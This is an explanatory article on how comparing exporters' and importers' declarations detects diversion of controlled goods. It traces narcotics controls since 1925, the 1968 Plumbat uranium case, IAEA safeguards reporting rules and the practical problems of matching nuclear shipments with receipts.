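# Matched export and import declarations: how comparing both sides' reports detects diversion of nuclear material, dual-use goods and AI chips

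## What comparing two reports of one shipment can show

Matched declarations are separate reports of the same transfer that the exporting and importing sides each send to a third party for comparison. Their purpose is to detect diversion, which means moving a controlled good from its declared use, user or destination to an undeclared one. Governments and international bodies have used the method for narcotics, nuclear material and chemicals that could be used in weapons, and there are now proposals to extend it to the processors that train large AI models.

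Suppose a company in country A sells 100 drums of a chemical to a company in country B. Each drum holds 250 kilograms, so the cargo weighs 25 tonnes. The chemical is a dual-use good, because a factory in B could use it to make flame retardant and a weapons programme could use it to make nerve agent. A's government tells the third party that 100 drums left for B, and B's government reports that 100 drums arrived from A. The third party then compares the two reports.

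### The four outcomes

The two reports can agree or give different amounts, or one side can report a transfer that the other does not. Each of these results can occur with or without diversion.

| What the two sides report | Innocent explanation | Guilty explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: 100 drums out. B: 100 drums in. | The drums travelled as declared. | The drums went elsewhere and B's importer filed a false receipt, or they arrived and later went to a weapons programme. |
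| A: 100 drums out. B: nothing. | B's report is late, or the ship turned back. | Someone stole or rerouted the drums on the way, or B is building a hidden stock. |
| A: nothing. B: 100 drums in. | A's exporter forgot to report, or named a transit country as the destination. | A's exporter evaded A's controls, or B invented an import to explain material it made in secret. |
| A: 100 drums out. B: 80 drums in. | One side miscounted or used different units. | Twenty drums left the cargo on the way, or B's importer kept them off the books. |

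The last three rows are mismatches. A mismatch with an innocent cause is a false alarm. Reconciliation means pairing the reports and finding out why some do not agree.

Two reports can count as agreeing even when their figures differ, because the third party comparing them has to decide how large a gap to ignore. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons, gives an example in its *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022). One country declares that it exported 55 tonnes of a chemical to another, which declares an import of only 20. The exporter checks its records and finds that 20 of the 55 tonnes were a different chemical. The OPCW doesn't pursue the remaining 15-tonne gap, because for chemicals of this class it pursues only gaps above 30 tonnes.

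An export without a matching import often has an innocent explanation, even though it is the mismatch that most obviously suggests a lost cargo. In *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching*, Gilligan, Snow and colleagues (2016) gave officials from several nuclear authorities a hypothetical case in which a country reports an export and learns two weeks later that the ship broke down and returned without delivering the cargo. In another of their cases, the exporter gives the code of a foreign facility that has already closed. If a chemical leaves in December and arrives in January, the exporter reports it in one year and the importer in the next, so a single legitimate shipment produces a mismatch in both years.

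Theft is the simplest criminal explanation for a mismatch between the two reports, and it can happen even when both governments are honest. According to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport*, states reported 730 thefts or attempted thefts of radioactive material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) between 1993 and 2025. Almost 55% happened during transport, and in more than 59% of those cases the material is still missing. The figures cover all kinds of radioactive material, so they are weak evidence of how often thieves take weapons-usable cargo in international trade, but they do show that material is vulnerable while it moves between declared locations.

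The reverse case, an import without an export, often comes from transshipment, in which goods pass through a third country on the way to their destination. Suppose the 100 drums change ships in country T, and A's exporter mistakenly lists T as the destination. The third party then sees two mismatches: an export from A to T that T never reported receiving, and an import into B that A never reported sending there. The OPCW tells exporting countries to name the final destination rather than the transit country. It also warns that a government may not know what passes through a free port on its territory.

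Two honest reports can also disagree because the two sides use different definitions. The IAEA's accounting rules require separate reports for uranium pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment and for less refined material. In its *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Provision of Information to the IAEA*, the IAEA (2016) notes that a receiving state sometimes records as natural uranium what the shipping state regarded as ore concentrate. The receipt then has no matching shipment.

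Mismatches in quantity have the most ordinary causes. Someone may enter litres instead of kilograms, or write "1,500 tonnes" in a country where the comma marks a decimal. Someone may also report the weight of a whole mixture when only part of it is the controlled chemical. If the invented drums held an 80% solution, one side could truthfully report 25 tonnes of solution and the other 20 tonnes of the chemical. National rules also differ. In one OPCW example, the exporting country counts mixtures that contain more than 10% of a chemical and the importing country counts only those above 30%, so the exporter declares 25.8 tonnes and the importer 21 for the same trade. Both declarations follow the rules, so neither needs correcting.

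### What a mismatch is worth as evidence

A mismatch is a weak lead on its own because it can have so many innocent causes. Suppose smugglers divert two of 1,000 shipments on the way, and both show up as mismatches. If 5% of the honest shipments also fail to match, the third party must sort through about 50 false alarms to find the two diversions. Halving the error rate among honest reporters would help it more than any new power to punish liars, which is why so much of the technical writing on the subject concerns typing errors, codes and deadlines.

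The nuclear field has argued longest about what a lead must show to count as diversion. The IAEA uses safeguards, which consist of accounting, reporting and inspection, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, their purpose is to prevent diversion to nuclear weapons, but Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, found that "diversion" had no accepted definition. The IAEA's 2001 glossary had described it as the undeclared removal of declared material from a safeguarded facility. Carlson thought this far too narrow, since a state could escape the charge by never declaring the material. He interprets diversion as any use of nuclear material for a prohibited purpose, even if the material was never declared or physically moved.

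The 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary comes close to that reading. For states with comprehensive agreements, its definition of diversion includes removal from peaceful activities "for purposes unknown", a phrase from the model safeguards agreement of the early 1970s. Because of that phrase, missing material that nobody can account for may be enough, and inspectors may not have to find something like a bomb or a bomb programme. But Carlson adds that the IAEA's Board of Governors cannot conclude that material was diverted just because it does not know where the material went. The evidence has to make diversion more likely than not, and the agency must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation that the state offers, such as a ship that turned back.

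### Who compares the reports

The third party differs from one regime to the next, and in one important case there is none:

- For narcotics it was the Permanent Central Board, which a Geneva convention of 1925 created, and it is now the International Narcotics Control Board.
- For nuclear material it is the IAEA, which calls the comparison transit matching.
- For nuclear equipment it is again the IAEA, under a scheme of voluntary reports that the IAEA set up in 1993.
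- For dual-use goods sold to Iraq from 1996 it was a joint unit of United Nations weapons inspectors and the IAEA.
- For chemicals it is the OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat.
- For goods under sanctions on Russia no treaty names anyone, and economists and investigators compare the customs statistics that each country publishes.
- For AI chips no international body yet receives reports from both sides.

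The IAEA compares reports of individual batches. The Technical Secretariat compares yearly totals for each chemical and each pair of countries, according to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022). Totals are easier to collect but hide more discrepancies, because an overstatement in March can cancel out a missing cargo in October.

### How matching differs from licensing and inspection

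In export licensing, a government reviews the buyer, the good and the stated use before the sale and decides whether to allow it. The common rules for nuclear exports come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states. VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* says the group's guidelines aim to keep trade from contributing to nuclear weapons without hindering peaceful commerce. One part of the guidelines covers nuclear material and equipment built specifically for nuclear use, and the other covers dual-use items. The IAEA publishes the guidelines but is not a member of the group.

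A licence records what a company intends to ship, but the company may later send less, send it to someone else, or send nothing. The IAEA therefore advises national authorities to collect information both in the licence application and when a shipment leaves. The second report is essential for general licences, since one licence may cover a large quantity that leaves in many consignments over a long period. Shipments can also differ from plans for innocent reasons. For example, if a state announces an export of nuclear material and then cancels it without telling the IAEA, the IAEA will probably write to ask why the transfer never appeared in the state's accounts.

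For larger nuclear exports, states must notify the IAEA at least two weeks before packing, so that inspectors can check the quantity, take samples or seal the containers. Nardi, who ran the IAEA's data-processing section, wrote in 1986 that such inspections usually take place where the material starts and where it ends up. Between those points, the material is "in transit". Matching the two states' reports covers that stretch and costs far less than an escort, but it compares only documents, so two reports of 100 drums would agree even if the drums held water.

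### Three blind spots

Even a perfect comparison, with no typing errors and no late reports, misses diversion in three situations.

If both sides hide a transfer, the third party comparing their reports has no record from either and can't distinguish this from no trade. This can happen even when both governments are honest. In most regimes, companies report to their own government, which passes the figures on, so if two firms smuggle a shipment past both customs services, neither government knows of a transfer to report.

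Both sides may also confirm a transfer that did not happen as described. Suppose the drums leave A with papers for B, the ship unloads them in country C, and a front company in B files a receipt for 100 drums. The two reports match. This false match is arguably worse than no report, because it gives the third party a reason to stop looking.

The two reports will also match if the drums reach B, the importer reports them truthfully, and someone moves them to a weapons laboratory or over the border a month later. Only further controls inside B would catch that diversion, such as the running accounts and inspections that the IAEA maintains for nuclear material. If the drums go on to another country, that is a new export and should have its own pair of reports, but a seller and buyer who intend to break the rules will file neither.

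### Why the two reporters have to be independent

The second report is useful only to the extent that it could differ from the first. Suppose, again with invented figures, that A's side would lie about one shipment in 20 and B's side about one in 20. If the two sides act independently, both lie about the same shipment only once in 400, and even then the reports agree only if both happen to tell the same lie. If one owner controls both companies, they can coordinate their lies, so false reports match for one shipment in 20 and the second report gives the third party no more information.

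Common ownership is the obvious way for the two reports to lose their independence, but routine efforts to reduce false alarms can also weaken it. Gilligan and colleagues urge receiving plants to report a nuclear shipment under the shipper's batch name and declared weights, so that software can pair the two entries without human help. They also want national authorities to confirm receipts directly with their main trading partners. For honest countries this is sensible advice, and it would remove many of the mismatches that waste analysts' time. However, the importer's first report then partly copies the exporter's. Gilligan and colleagues expect plants to check what arrives and send corrections afterwards, but until someone in B weighs the drums, B's report provides no independent evidence of their weight.

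## Narcotics statistics, a missing uranium cargo and the first nuclear reporting rules, 1925 to 1974

As early as 1925, governments wrote a two-sided check on the drug trade into a treaty. Doctors needed morphine, heroin and cocaine, so governments could not close the factories. But licensed manufacturers produced far more than medicine required, and much of the surplus reached smugglers. The Hague Opium Convention of 1912 had committed its members to control the trade, but it assigned no international body to collect their figures. Governments filled that gap with a second International Opium Convention, agreed at Geneva on 19 February 1925, which took effect in September 1928.

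### How the 1925 convention compared reports

Articles 12 and 13 of the Geneva convention put each consignment through a sequence of papers:

1. The importer's government approves the purchase and issues an import certificate, which the exporter shows to his own government.
2. The exporter's government issues an export authorisation. One copy travels with the drugs, and the government sends another directly to the government of the importing country.
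3. When the drugs arrive, or when the period allowed for the import runs out, the importing government writes on the authorisation how much came in and returns it.

The main safeguard is the copy that one government sends directly to the other. A smuggler could show a forged import certificate to officials in the exporting country, but they would then write to a ministry that had never issued it. If he sold the drugs on the way instead, the importing government could not certify that they had arrived. Either fraud is detected only if officials in both countries read and answer their correspondence.

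This exchange involved no third party. A separate set of figures went to the Permanent Central Board, whose eight experts were appointed by the Council of the League of Nations and could not hold posts that made them dependent on their governments. Within four weeks of the end of each quarter, every member country had to send the Board its imports from and exports to each country, for each drug. The Board could then compare one country's morphine exports to a neighbour with the imports the neighbour recorded. Because the Board received only quarterly totals, a parcel that left in March and arrived in April caused mismatches in two quarters, much as a chemical shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January now causes mismatches in two years of declarations.

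The Board had no inspectors, but it could ask a government for an explanation if the figures suggested that drugs were piling up in its country or that the country might become a centre of smuggling. If the answer was unsatisfactory, it could alert the other members and the League's Council and recommend that nobody export the drug there until the matter was settled. A halt in exports would have been serious for a country without its own drug factories, because its hospitals depended on imports.

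The convention was weakest against smuggling from countries that had not joined it. Around 1930, factories in Istanbul supplied traffickers on a large scale, but Turkey did not join until 1933. A consignment smuggled from Istanbul therefore appeared in no country's quarterly return, and the Board had no reports to compare.

A further convention in 1931 required governments to estimate in advance how much of each drug their countries needed for the year. When export returns showed that a country's suppliers had together exceeded its estimate, the Board told all members, and they had to stop authorising new exports to that country for the rest of the year. The estimates let the Board spot suspicious trade even when the exporter's and importer's reports matched for every shipment.

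The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 kept the certificates, the estimates and the quarterly trade statistics, and the International Narcotics Control Board took over the comparison in 1968. Since 2006 the board has also run PEN Online, a system of pre-export notices for the chemicals from which traffickers make drugs. The exporting country's authorities enter a planned shipment, and the importing country's authorities can object before it leaves. An importing government that has never heard of the supposed buyer can therefore stop the sale, whereas the quarterly returns of the 1920s could only reveal a loss weeks or months later. However, a pre-export notice does not show whether the goods arrived.

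### The uranium that left Antwerp in 1968

Early in 1969, officials at Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, discovered that a whole uranium cargo was missing by asking the Italian company due to receive it whether it had arrived. Six states had founded Euratom by a treaty of 1957. Article 77 of that treaty, as summarised in the IAEA's 2022 glossary, requires the Community's Commission to satisfy itself that nobody diverts ores and other nuclear materials from the uses their users have declared.

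According to TIME's *Uranium*, an investigation published after the loss became public, the ship *Scheersberg A* left Antwerp on 17 November 1968 with 560 drums of yellowcake, a crude uranium concentrate. The cargo weighed 200 tons, was worth $3.7 million and was declared as bound for Genoa. Fifteen days later the ship docked at Iskenderun in Turkey, riding high in the water, without the uranium.

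The nominal buyer was Asmara Chemie, a West German petrochemical company that had never bought uranium before. It had signed the contract with a Belgian mineral firm in March 1968, at first on behalf of a seaweed-processing company in Casablanca. According to TIME, that destination was a problem because Morocco was outside the Common Market and nuclear material needed a special permit to leave the Community. In August the two firms amended the contract and told the Community that the uranium would go to SAICA, a paint company in Milan, which would mix it with another substance and return it to Asmara in the same drums. The declared route now stayed inside the Community, so no permit was needed.

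SAICA had no history of using uranium either. Its chairman later told TIME that he had wondered about the deal, but he accepted $12,000 in advance for equipment. The drums were loaded under the label "plumbat", a lead derivative, which gave the affair its name. A few days after the ship sailed, Asmara told SAICA by telephone that it was lost and the company could keep the money.

SAICA therefore knew within days that no uranium was coming. Euratom found out only about two months after the ship sailed, when, according to TIME, it routinely asked SAICA whether the cargo had arrived and SAICA said it had not. The ship had been empty for about six weeks by then.

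The question to the consignee, SAICA, succeeded because the plotters controlled only part of the paperwork. According to TIME, the seller's German customer knew the drums would never reach Italy, and Israeli intelligence secretly owned the ship. But SAICA had no stake in keeping up the story and told the truth. If it had confirmed the delivery, Euratom would have had two matching reports and no reason to look further, at least until someone asked why the drums had not gone back to Asmara.

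The response was much less successful. Euratom had no police powers, and after a few months it asked the security forces of Western countries for help. West Germany began an investigation in 1969 but soon halted it without explanation. The Community's investigators found evidence against a hijacking, since the firm that shipped the uranium knew it would not arrive, but they recovered none of the cargo. The governments involved kept the loss quiet for about nine years, until Paul Leventhal, a former counsel to a US Senate committee, disclosed it at a conference in Salzburg.

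TIME concluded that the uranium went to Israel for the reactor at Dimona. It did not name the sources for its central claim, but company documents support part of the story. A Liberian company bought the ship less than two months before the voyage, and its president was a man who admitted in 1973 to being an Israeli agent. Asmara's founder denied any knowledge of the purchase, and officials in Bonn would neither confirm nor deny a role. Israel is the most likely destination on this evidence, but the shipping record and the consignee's statement could not establish where the uranium went after it failed to reach Milan.

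### The IAEA's rules before the Non-Proliferation Treaty

When the *Scheersberg A* sailed, the IAEA's reporting rules, set out in Information Circular 66 (INFCIRC/66), covered only particular items. The IAEA document *The Agency's Safeguards System* traces the rules from a first version in 1961 to a revised system in 1965, which the agency's board extended to reprocessing plants in 1966 and to uranium conversion and fuel fabrication plants in 1968.

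These rules bound a state only if a separate safeguards agreement included them, not through IAEA membership alone. They applied only to the material or plant in that agreement, such as a reactor that one country had supplied to another. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the text, which deals with transfers in three places.

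- **Paragraph 28** forbids a transfer of safeguarded material out of a state until the IAEA is satisfied about what will happen to it. The material may go back to its original supplier, for instance, or to a state where the IAEA has arranged to safeguard it. Under some conditions it may also go to a state with comparable safeguards that the IAEA accepts.
- **Paragraph 43** gives a state at most two weeks to report a transfer that significantly changes the amount of safeguarded material in a facility, unless the transfer required advance notice. The state must give the amount, the nature of the material and its intended use.
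- **Paragraph 54** lets the IAEA inspect substantial amounts before they leave, for which the state must give "sufficient advance notice". The text puts no number on either "substantial" or "sufficient".

States also sent routine accounts of what they received and shipped. For a reactor, they did this two to twelve times a year, as agreed with the IAEA.

The 1968 text does not require the exporting and importing governments to notify the IAEA of the same transfer, jointly or separately. Only an individual agreement could impose that duty. The main protection was paragraph 28, which works like a licence in that material may leave only after the IAEA has settled where it will be under control. If both states had agreements, their accounts would eventually show a shipment and a receipt that someone could compare. If the recipient had no agreement, paragraph 28 could still stop the transfer,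 but only if the material was already under safeguards in the exporting state, which freshly mined uranium in ordinary trade usually was not.

### Who reports under the 1971 model agreement

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required each non-nuclear-weapon state that joined to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, wherever it came from. The treaty's nuclear-weapon states are the United States, Russia (originally the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. On 20 April 1971 the IAEA's board approved INFCIRC/153, which is still the model for these safeguards agreements.

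Under the model agreement, some state must always be responsible for the material. Paragraph 12 says that the IAEA stops applying safeguards in the exporting state only when the recipient has taken over responsibility, and that it must keep a record of each transfer and of any safeguards that resume in the receiving state. Under paragraph 91, the two states agree on when the handover happens, which can be no later than the material's arrival at its destination. If a cargo vanishes before then, the exporting state is still responsible for it. A state does not become responsible because the ship crosses its territory or flies its flag, so Liberia, the flag state of the *Scheersberg A*, would not have had to account to the IAEA for the ship's cargo under these terms.

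The duty to give notice beforehand depends on a unit called the effective kilogram, which weights material by how readily a state could use it in a bomb. Plutonium counts at its full weight. For uranium of 1% enrichment or more, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, which is the share of the isotopes that sustain a chain reaction. Less enriched uranium counts for very little. The formula gives these equivalents:

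| Material | Amount equal to one effective kilogram |
| --- | --- |
| Plutonium | 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 90% | about 1.2 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20% | 25 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 4%, typical of reactor fuel | 625 kg |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes |
| Uranium depleted to 0.5% or below, or thorium | 20 tonnes |

An exporting state must notify the IAEA of any planned transfer above one effective kilogram. Paragraph 92 also covers split cargoes, by counting together smaller shipments to the same state within three months. The notice must identify the material and the part of the plant it will leave, with the expected quantity and composition if possible. It must also give the receiving state, the approximate dates of dispatch and arrival, and the point at which the recipient will take over. The detailed arrangements that the IAEA negotiates with each state include a model form for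 the notice.

Paragraph 95 gives the importing state a matching duty, with the same threshold. The state must give notice as early as possible, and no later than the day it takes responsibility for the material. Its notice covers the material, the handover point, the expected arrival, the delivery address and the date of unpacking. The two notices overlap on the facts that matter for a comparison, although paragraph 95 does not require the importer to name the country that sent the cargo.

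The importer's notice gives inspectors a second chance to check the material, when the recipient unpacks it. Inspectors need to give only 24 hours' warning before visiting either the exporter or the recipient. Nothing the IAEA does or plans may delay the shipment or the unpacking, so an inspector who arrives late will find that the container has already gone.

Transfers below the threshold require no advance notice, but the state must still report them. Paragraph 63 requires a state to report every change in its stocks, including imports and exports, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change happened. These reports describe each batch and, where appropriate, its origin and destination. The IAEA later relies mainly on them to match shipments with receipts. A state could send slightly less than a kilogram of plutonium abroad every four months without advance notice, but each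 shipment should still appear in its monthly accounts.

The model also defines a shipper/receiver difference as the gap between the quantity the shipping side stated and the quantity "as measured at the receiving material balance area", the receiving plant's accounting zone, so the recipient is expected to take its own measurement. Paragraph 32 requires each state to have procedures for finding and evaluating such gaps, but these procedures cannot reveal a gap if the plant has merely copied the sender's weight into its books.

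Paragraph 94 applies when the recipient country will not place the material under IAEA safeguards. The exporting state must then arrange for the recipient to confirm to the IAEA that the transfer took place, within three months of accepting responsibility for the material. Read literally, this deadline never starts if the recipient never accepts responsibility. Paragraph 97 offers stronger protection against theft. It requires a special report if an unusual incident, including a significant delay, suggests that material may have been lost in an international transfer. The model does not specify how many days make a delay significant.

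### Why yellowcake gets a weaker check

States report less refined uranium separately because full accounting begins only at the purity set by paragraph 34(c). They call material below that purity "pre-34(c)" material, which includes most yellowcake. Safeguards do not cover mining or ore processing.

For this earlier stage, paragraph 34(a) requires a state to tell the IAEA the quantity, composition and destination of what it exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state. Paragraph 34(b) requires an importer to report the quantity and composition, but not the origin. Neither clause sets a deadline in days, and 34(a) does not cover exports to nuclear-weapon states. Someone matching the two reports may therefore have little more than a weight and a chemical description to compare. Neither duty applies if the uranium is for "specifically non-nuclear purposes".

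Those limits matter for a case like Plumbat. If Belgium and Italy had both been reporting as separate states under the 1971 model, a paint company could have claimed a non-nuclear use for a uranium compound, perhaps as a pigment. If officials had accepted the claim, neither country would have had anything to report. Euratom's rules were broader, because Article 77 covers the declared use of ores as well as refined materials.

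If the uranium had been purer, the full set of duties would have applied. Two hundred tonnes of natural uranium is 20 effective kilograms, far above the threshold for notices from both sides. Inspectors could have sealed the drums at Antwerp and waited for them in Milan. Without an inspection, the accounts would not have shown a problem much sooner than Euratom asked about the cargo. If the ship had reached Genoa before the end of November, the shipment and receipt reports would both have been due by 30 December, about six weeks after it sailed, compared with the roughly two months Euratom took to ask.

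### The voluntary reports of 1974

The 1971 model binds states that sign comprehensive agreements, and the treaty does not require nuclear-weapon states to sign one. That left a hole in the middle of the nuclear trade, since in the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union supplied most of the world's enriched uranium. Japan, for example, would have to report fuel that arrived from America under such an agreement, but America had no matching duty to report that it had sent it. For material above the thresholds, the duties under the model look like this:

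| Direction of trade | Exporter's duty | Importer's duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between two non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty | Advance notice and accounts | Advance notice and accounts |
| From such a state to a nuclear-weapon state | Advance notice and accounts, and arranging confirmation if the material will not be under IAEA safeguards | None of its own |
| From a nuclear-weapon state to such a state | None | Advance notice and accounts |
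| Between two nuclear-weapon states | None | None |

In July 1974, three of the nuclear-weapon states moved to supply the missing trade reports. The IAEA's *Notification to the Agency of Exports and Imports of Nuclear Material* (1974) records letters of 10 July in which the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States said they had decided to send the IAEA information on their exports and imports of nuclear material from then on, to help with its safeguards work. The circular, INFCIRC/207, came out on 26 July, according to the IAEA's *Information Circulars*. This was an unusual joint step for the two superpowers during the Cold War, but a small concession, since reports on trade did not open their weapons plants to inspectors.

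France followed with a letter in February 1984 and China with one in November 1991, both before they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. France therefore made no reports under the scheme for ten years after the first letters, and China made none for 17. If a non-nuclear-weapon state reported a delivery from either country during those years, the IAEA could check the import on the spot but had no supplier's report under the scheme to compare it with. The more serious problem was that the IAEA could not use the supplier's figures to find a delivery that the recipient had hidden. A country that builds a secret stock will leave the delivery out of its own accounts, so an honest report from the supplier may be the only written trace.

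Paragraph 69 of the model agreement requires a state to clarify any report when the IAEA asks, but a government that reports voluntarily under the letters can answer slowly or stop reporting without breaking that rule. All five nuclear-weapon states have since concluded safeguards agreements on the 1971 pattern. The IAEA calls these agreements voluntary offers, and they do not put all of the countries' nuclear material under safeguards as a comprehensive agreement does.

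Some governments have made parts of this reporting compulsory through domestic law or later treaties. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires licensees to give notice of certain imports above one effective kilogram, counting together all shipments a licensee expects from the same country within any 90 days. An American company can therefore break the law by failing to report a transfer, even where the US government's promise to the IAEA is voluntary.

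Britain's Additional Protocol, a supplementary safeguards agreement, also requires it to declare certain exports of uranium to a non-nuclear-weapon state, and certain imports from one, once they exceed ten tonnes (UK government, 2024). Smaller shipments count if they total more than ten tonnes in a year, so to avoid a declaration, a trader who divides a large cargo has to spread it over a much longer period than the three months in the 1971 model.

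## How the IAEA matches nuclear shipments with receipts

Governments report their nuclear trade to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna, under either a safeguards agreement or a voluntary letter. Software and analysts there try to match every shipment with a receipt. They found receipts for at least 98% of the international shipment records for 1982 to 1984. Software made at most 27% of the matches in any of those years, and in 2016 it could still match only about a quarter of foreign transfers. Analysts had to compare the remaining entries and decide whether they described the same cargo.

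### The units of account

Nuclear plants keep accounts of their material. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) compares this to financial accounting and stock control, but warns of "vast differences" between them. The closest equivalent to an account is the material balance area, which may be all or part of a plant. The operator must be able to determine how much material enters and leaves the area, and to take an inventory of what is inside. Nardi, in *Transferencias internacionales de materiales nucleares* (1986), counted 902 of these areas in 819 nuclear facilities.

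Material moves between areas in batches. A batch is a portion that the operator accounts for as one unit, with a single set of measurements or specifications for its composition and quantity. It might be one cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process, or a set of identical fuel assemblies. Batch names must be unique only within an area, so the plant that receives a batch can rename it.

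When a batch enters or leaves an area, the state records the change in its monthly accounts, which the IAEA calls inventory change reports. *Nuclear Safeguards Reporting System Requirements Specification* (Cain, Kovacic and colleagues, 2018) explains the format to programmers who write national reporting software. The state numbers each area's reports from 1 without gaps, and numbers the entries in each report the same way. The area, report number and entry number together identify a single entry, so the state can correct it years later without confusing it with another.

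States report in one of two formats. The older one has fixed fields because it follows the 80-column punched cards of the early 1970s, and a state can still file it on paper. The newer one labels each field and works only electronically. Both require states to distinguish clearly between the letter O and the number zero, because one wrong character in a batch name can stop the software from finding a match.

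The IAEA judges how serious a gap is by the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For uranium, the IAEA counts only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the significant quantity is 25 kg in highly enriched uranium or 75 kg in low-enriched uranium. A different unit, the effective kilogram of the 1971 model agreement, determines whether a state must announce a transfer in advance.

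### From report to match

Nardi described the procedure in 1986, and its main steps were still in use when Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, reviewed it in 2016:

1. The IAEA loads each report into its safeguards database, and software checks that the entries are valid and follow the reporting rules.
2. A query picks out the entries that record a shipment to another country and lists them.
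3. For each shipment on the list, the software searches for a receipt from the country that the shipper named. If a receipt meets strict criteria, including an identical batch name, the software marks the shipment as matched. This is machine matching.
4. Analysts look for the remaining receipts by hand.
5. Every quarter, the IAEA sends receiving states an import communication, which lists transfers that other states have reported sending to them.
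6. Every six months, it sends shipping states a statement of their transfers that shows which ones no receipt has confirmed.
7. If the shipment stays unmatched, the IAEA questions the states and may have inspectors follow it up.

The criteria for machine matching are strict because a wrong match would take the shipment off the list, and nobody would look for it again. Nardi accepted that the software would miss many true matches in return for a very low chance of a false one.

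If a state has deliberately left a delivery out of its accounts, the import communication also shows it that the supplier reported the delivery. The state can then file a late receipt and attribute the omission to a clerical error. This still helps safeguards, because the material enters the state's books and inspectors can ask to see it. But the IAEA may never learn whether the omission was deliberate.

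In 1986, states with older agreements under INFCIRC/66 could notify the IAEA of a shipment jointly. Some did so on a standard form, while others notified it separately in whatever format they liked. The shipper signed the joint form, and the recipient countersigned a copy that went to the IAEA. A joint form needs no matching, because both sides have signed the same description of the cargo. But the IAEA has little chance of catching a disagreement, because the two sides have settled any differences before it receives the form.

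### A match that fails twice

One of Nardi's examples shows how two small errors can make the matching software fail. The records below add invented details to that example. A fuel plant in state A sends 24 fuel assemblies to a power reactor in state B.

| | A's shipment entry | B's receipt entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Material balance area | AFP1 | BRX2 |
| Report and entry | Report 41, entry 7 | Report 18, entry 3 |
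| Date | 12 March | 9 April |
| Other country | X (should be B) | A |
| Batch name | FA-0317 | R2-114 |
| Items | 24 | 24 |
| Uranium | 11,040 kg | 11,040 kg |
| Uranium-235 | 441.6 kg | 441.6 kg |

Someone in A entered the code for country X by mistake, and staff at B's reactor renamed the batch to match their refuelling records. The two entries otherwise agree.

Under the 30-day rule, A's report is due by 30 April and B's by 30 May. The software searches X's reports for a batch named FA-0317 and finds nothing, so the next import communication goes to X. X's officials truthfully answer that they know of no such delivery. Nobody asks B, because the search starts from the shipment and A's entry does not mention B.

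A then learns from the semi-annual statement that its shipment is unconfirmed. Its officials check the shipping papers, find the wrong code and correct entry 7. The software now searches B's reports but still finds no batch named FA-0317. An analyst compares the dates, weights and item counts, and manually marks the shipment as matched. By then, half a year may have passed since the fuel, which contains almost six significant quantities, left A. The IAEA had no confirmed record of its arrival during that time.

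Either error alone would have been easier to fix. An analyst with the right country code could have gone straight to B's receipts for the spring, and if the batch names had matched, a search of all countries would have found R2's fuel at once. With both errors, the analyst can compare only dates and quantities, and fuel assemblies of one type all weigh about the same.

The original entries also fit a guilty explanation, in which A sent one cargo to X, which hid it, and a second cargo to B without reporting it. In that case, an analyst who paired the two entries by weight alone would remove both leads from the list. The shipping papers settle the question in this example, so A's check of its own files is more reliable than an IAEA analyst's guess.

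### When one batch becomes several

The reactor might also have entered the 24 assemblies as four batches of six. Cain and colleagues tell programmers to allow for this and for the reverse, in which one receipt covers several shipments. Some matches may have several entries on both sides. Software that searches for one receipt with the shipper's name and full weight will fail to match any of these records.

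Shipments are harder to match when the receiver combines batches. Suppose a plant receives three batches of uranium powder, of 1,500, 1,480 and 1,510 kg, and records them as one batch of 4,490 kg. An analyst has to work out which shipments add up to that weight. If there are 20 unmatched shipments of similar size, there are 1,140 ways to choose three of them, and several may come close to the right total. The analyst could identify the right three immediately from the shippers' batch names if the plant had recorded them.

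Cain and colleagues advise states to do some of this matching themselves. For domestic shipments, a state can compare the shipper's and receiver's reports before sending them to the IAEA, and its software can raise an alarm if no receipt is reported within a set time. For exports, the state never sees the other country's accounts, so it should get confirmation from the trading partner and record that instead. The plant that sent the material should alert its government if confirmation is late, allowing extra time for longer journeys abroad.

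### When the weights disagree

The shipment and receipt reports can match even if some material is missing, because the receiving plant may at first have copied the shipper's weight. A shipper/receiver difference appears only when the plant takes its own measurement, and states report it as a separate entry with its own code.

Staff at a power reactor can rarely produce an independent figure for the uranium they receive, because they cannot open the fuel assemblies to weigh it. They can count the assemblies and check their serial numbers. Plants that receive powder, solutions or uranium hexafluoride can weigh and sample the material, so differences between their figures and the shipper's are more informative.

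Some difference between the shipper's and receiver's figures is normal, because no measurement is exact. Suppose a shipment contains 2,000 kg of uranium, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 kg. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 kg. A shortfall of 3 kg would be unremarkable, but one of 12 kg is more than four standard errors and needs an explanation.

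Small shortfalls can also add up. Over 50 such shipments, random errors would typically leave a total difference of about 20 kg, because they partly cancel out. If every shipment arrived 2 kg short, the total would be 100 kg, even though no single shipment would stand out. Someone may be taking a little each time, or one plant may have a badly calibrated scale. At an enrichment of 4%, the missing 100 kg would contain 4 kg of uranium-235, far less than a significant quantity.

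Faulty measurement is common enough to cause such patterns in practice. The IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) identified 21 material balance areas with biased or poor measurements, poor bookkeeping, or both. Evaluations there produced statistically significant results, or biased trends, for three measures:

- shipper/receiver differences
- material unaccounted for, the amount missing when the operator compares the books with the stock
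- the difference statistic, which compares the operator's figures with the inspectors'

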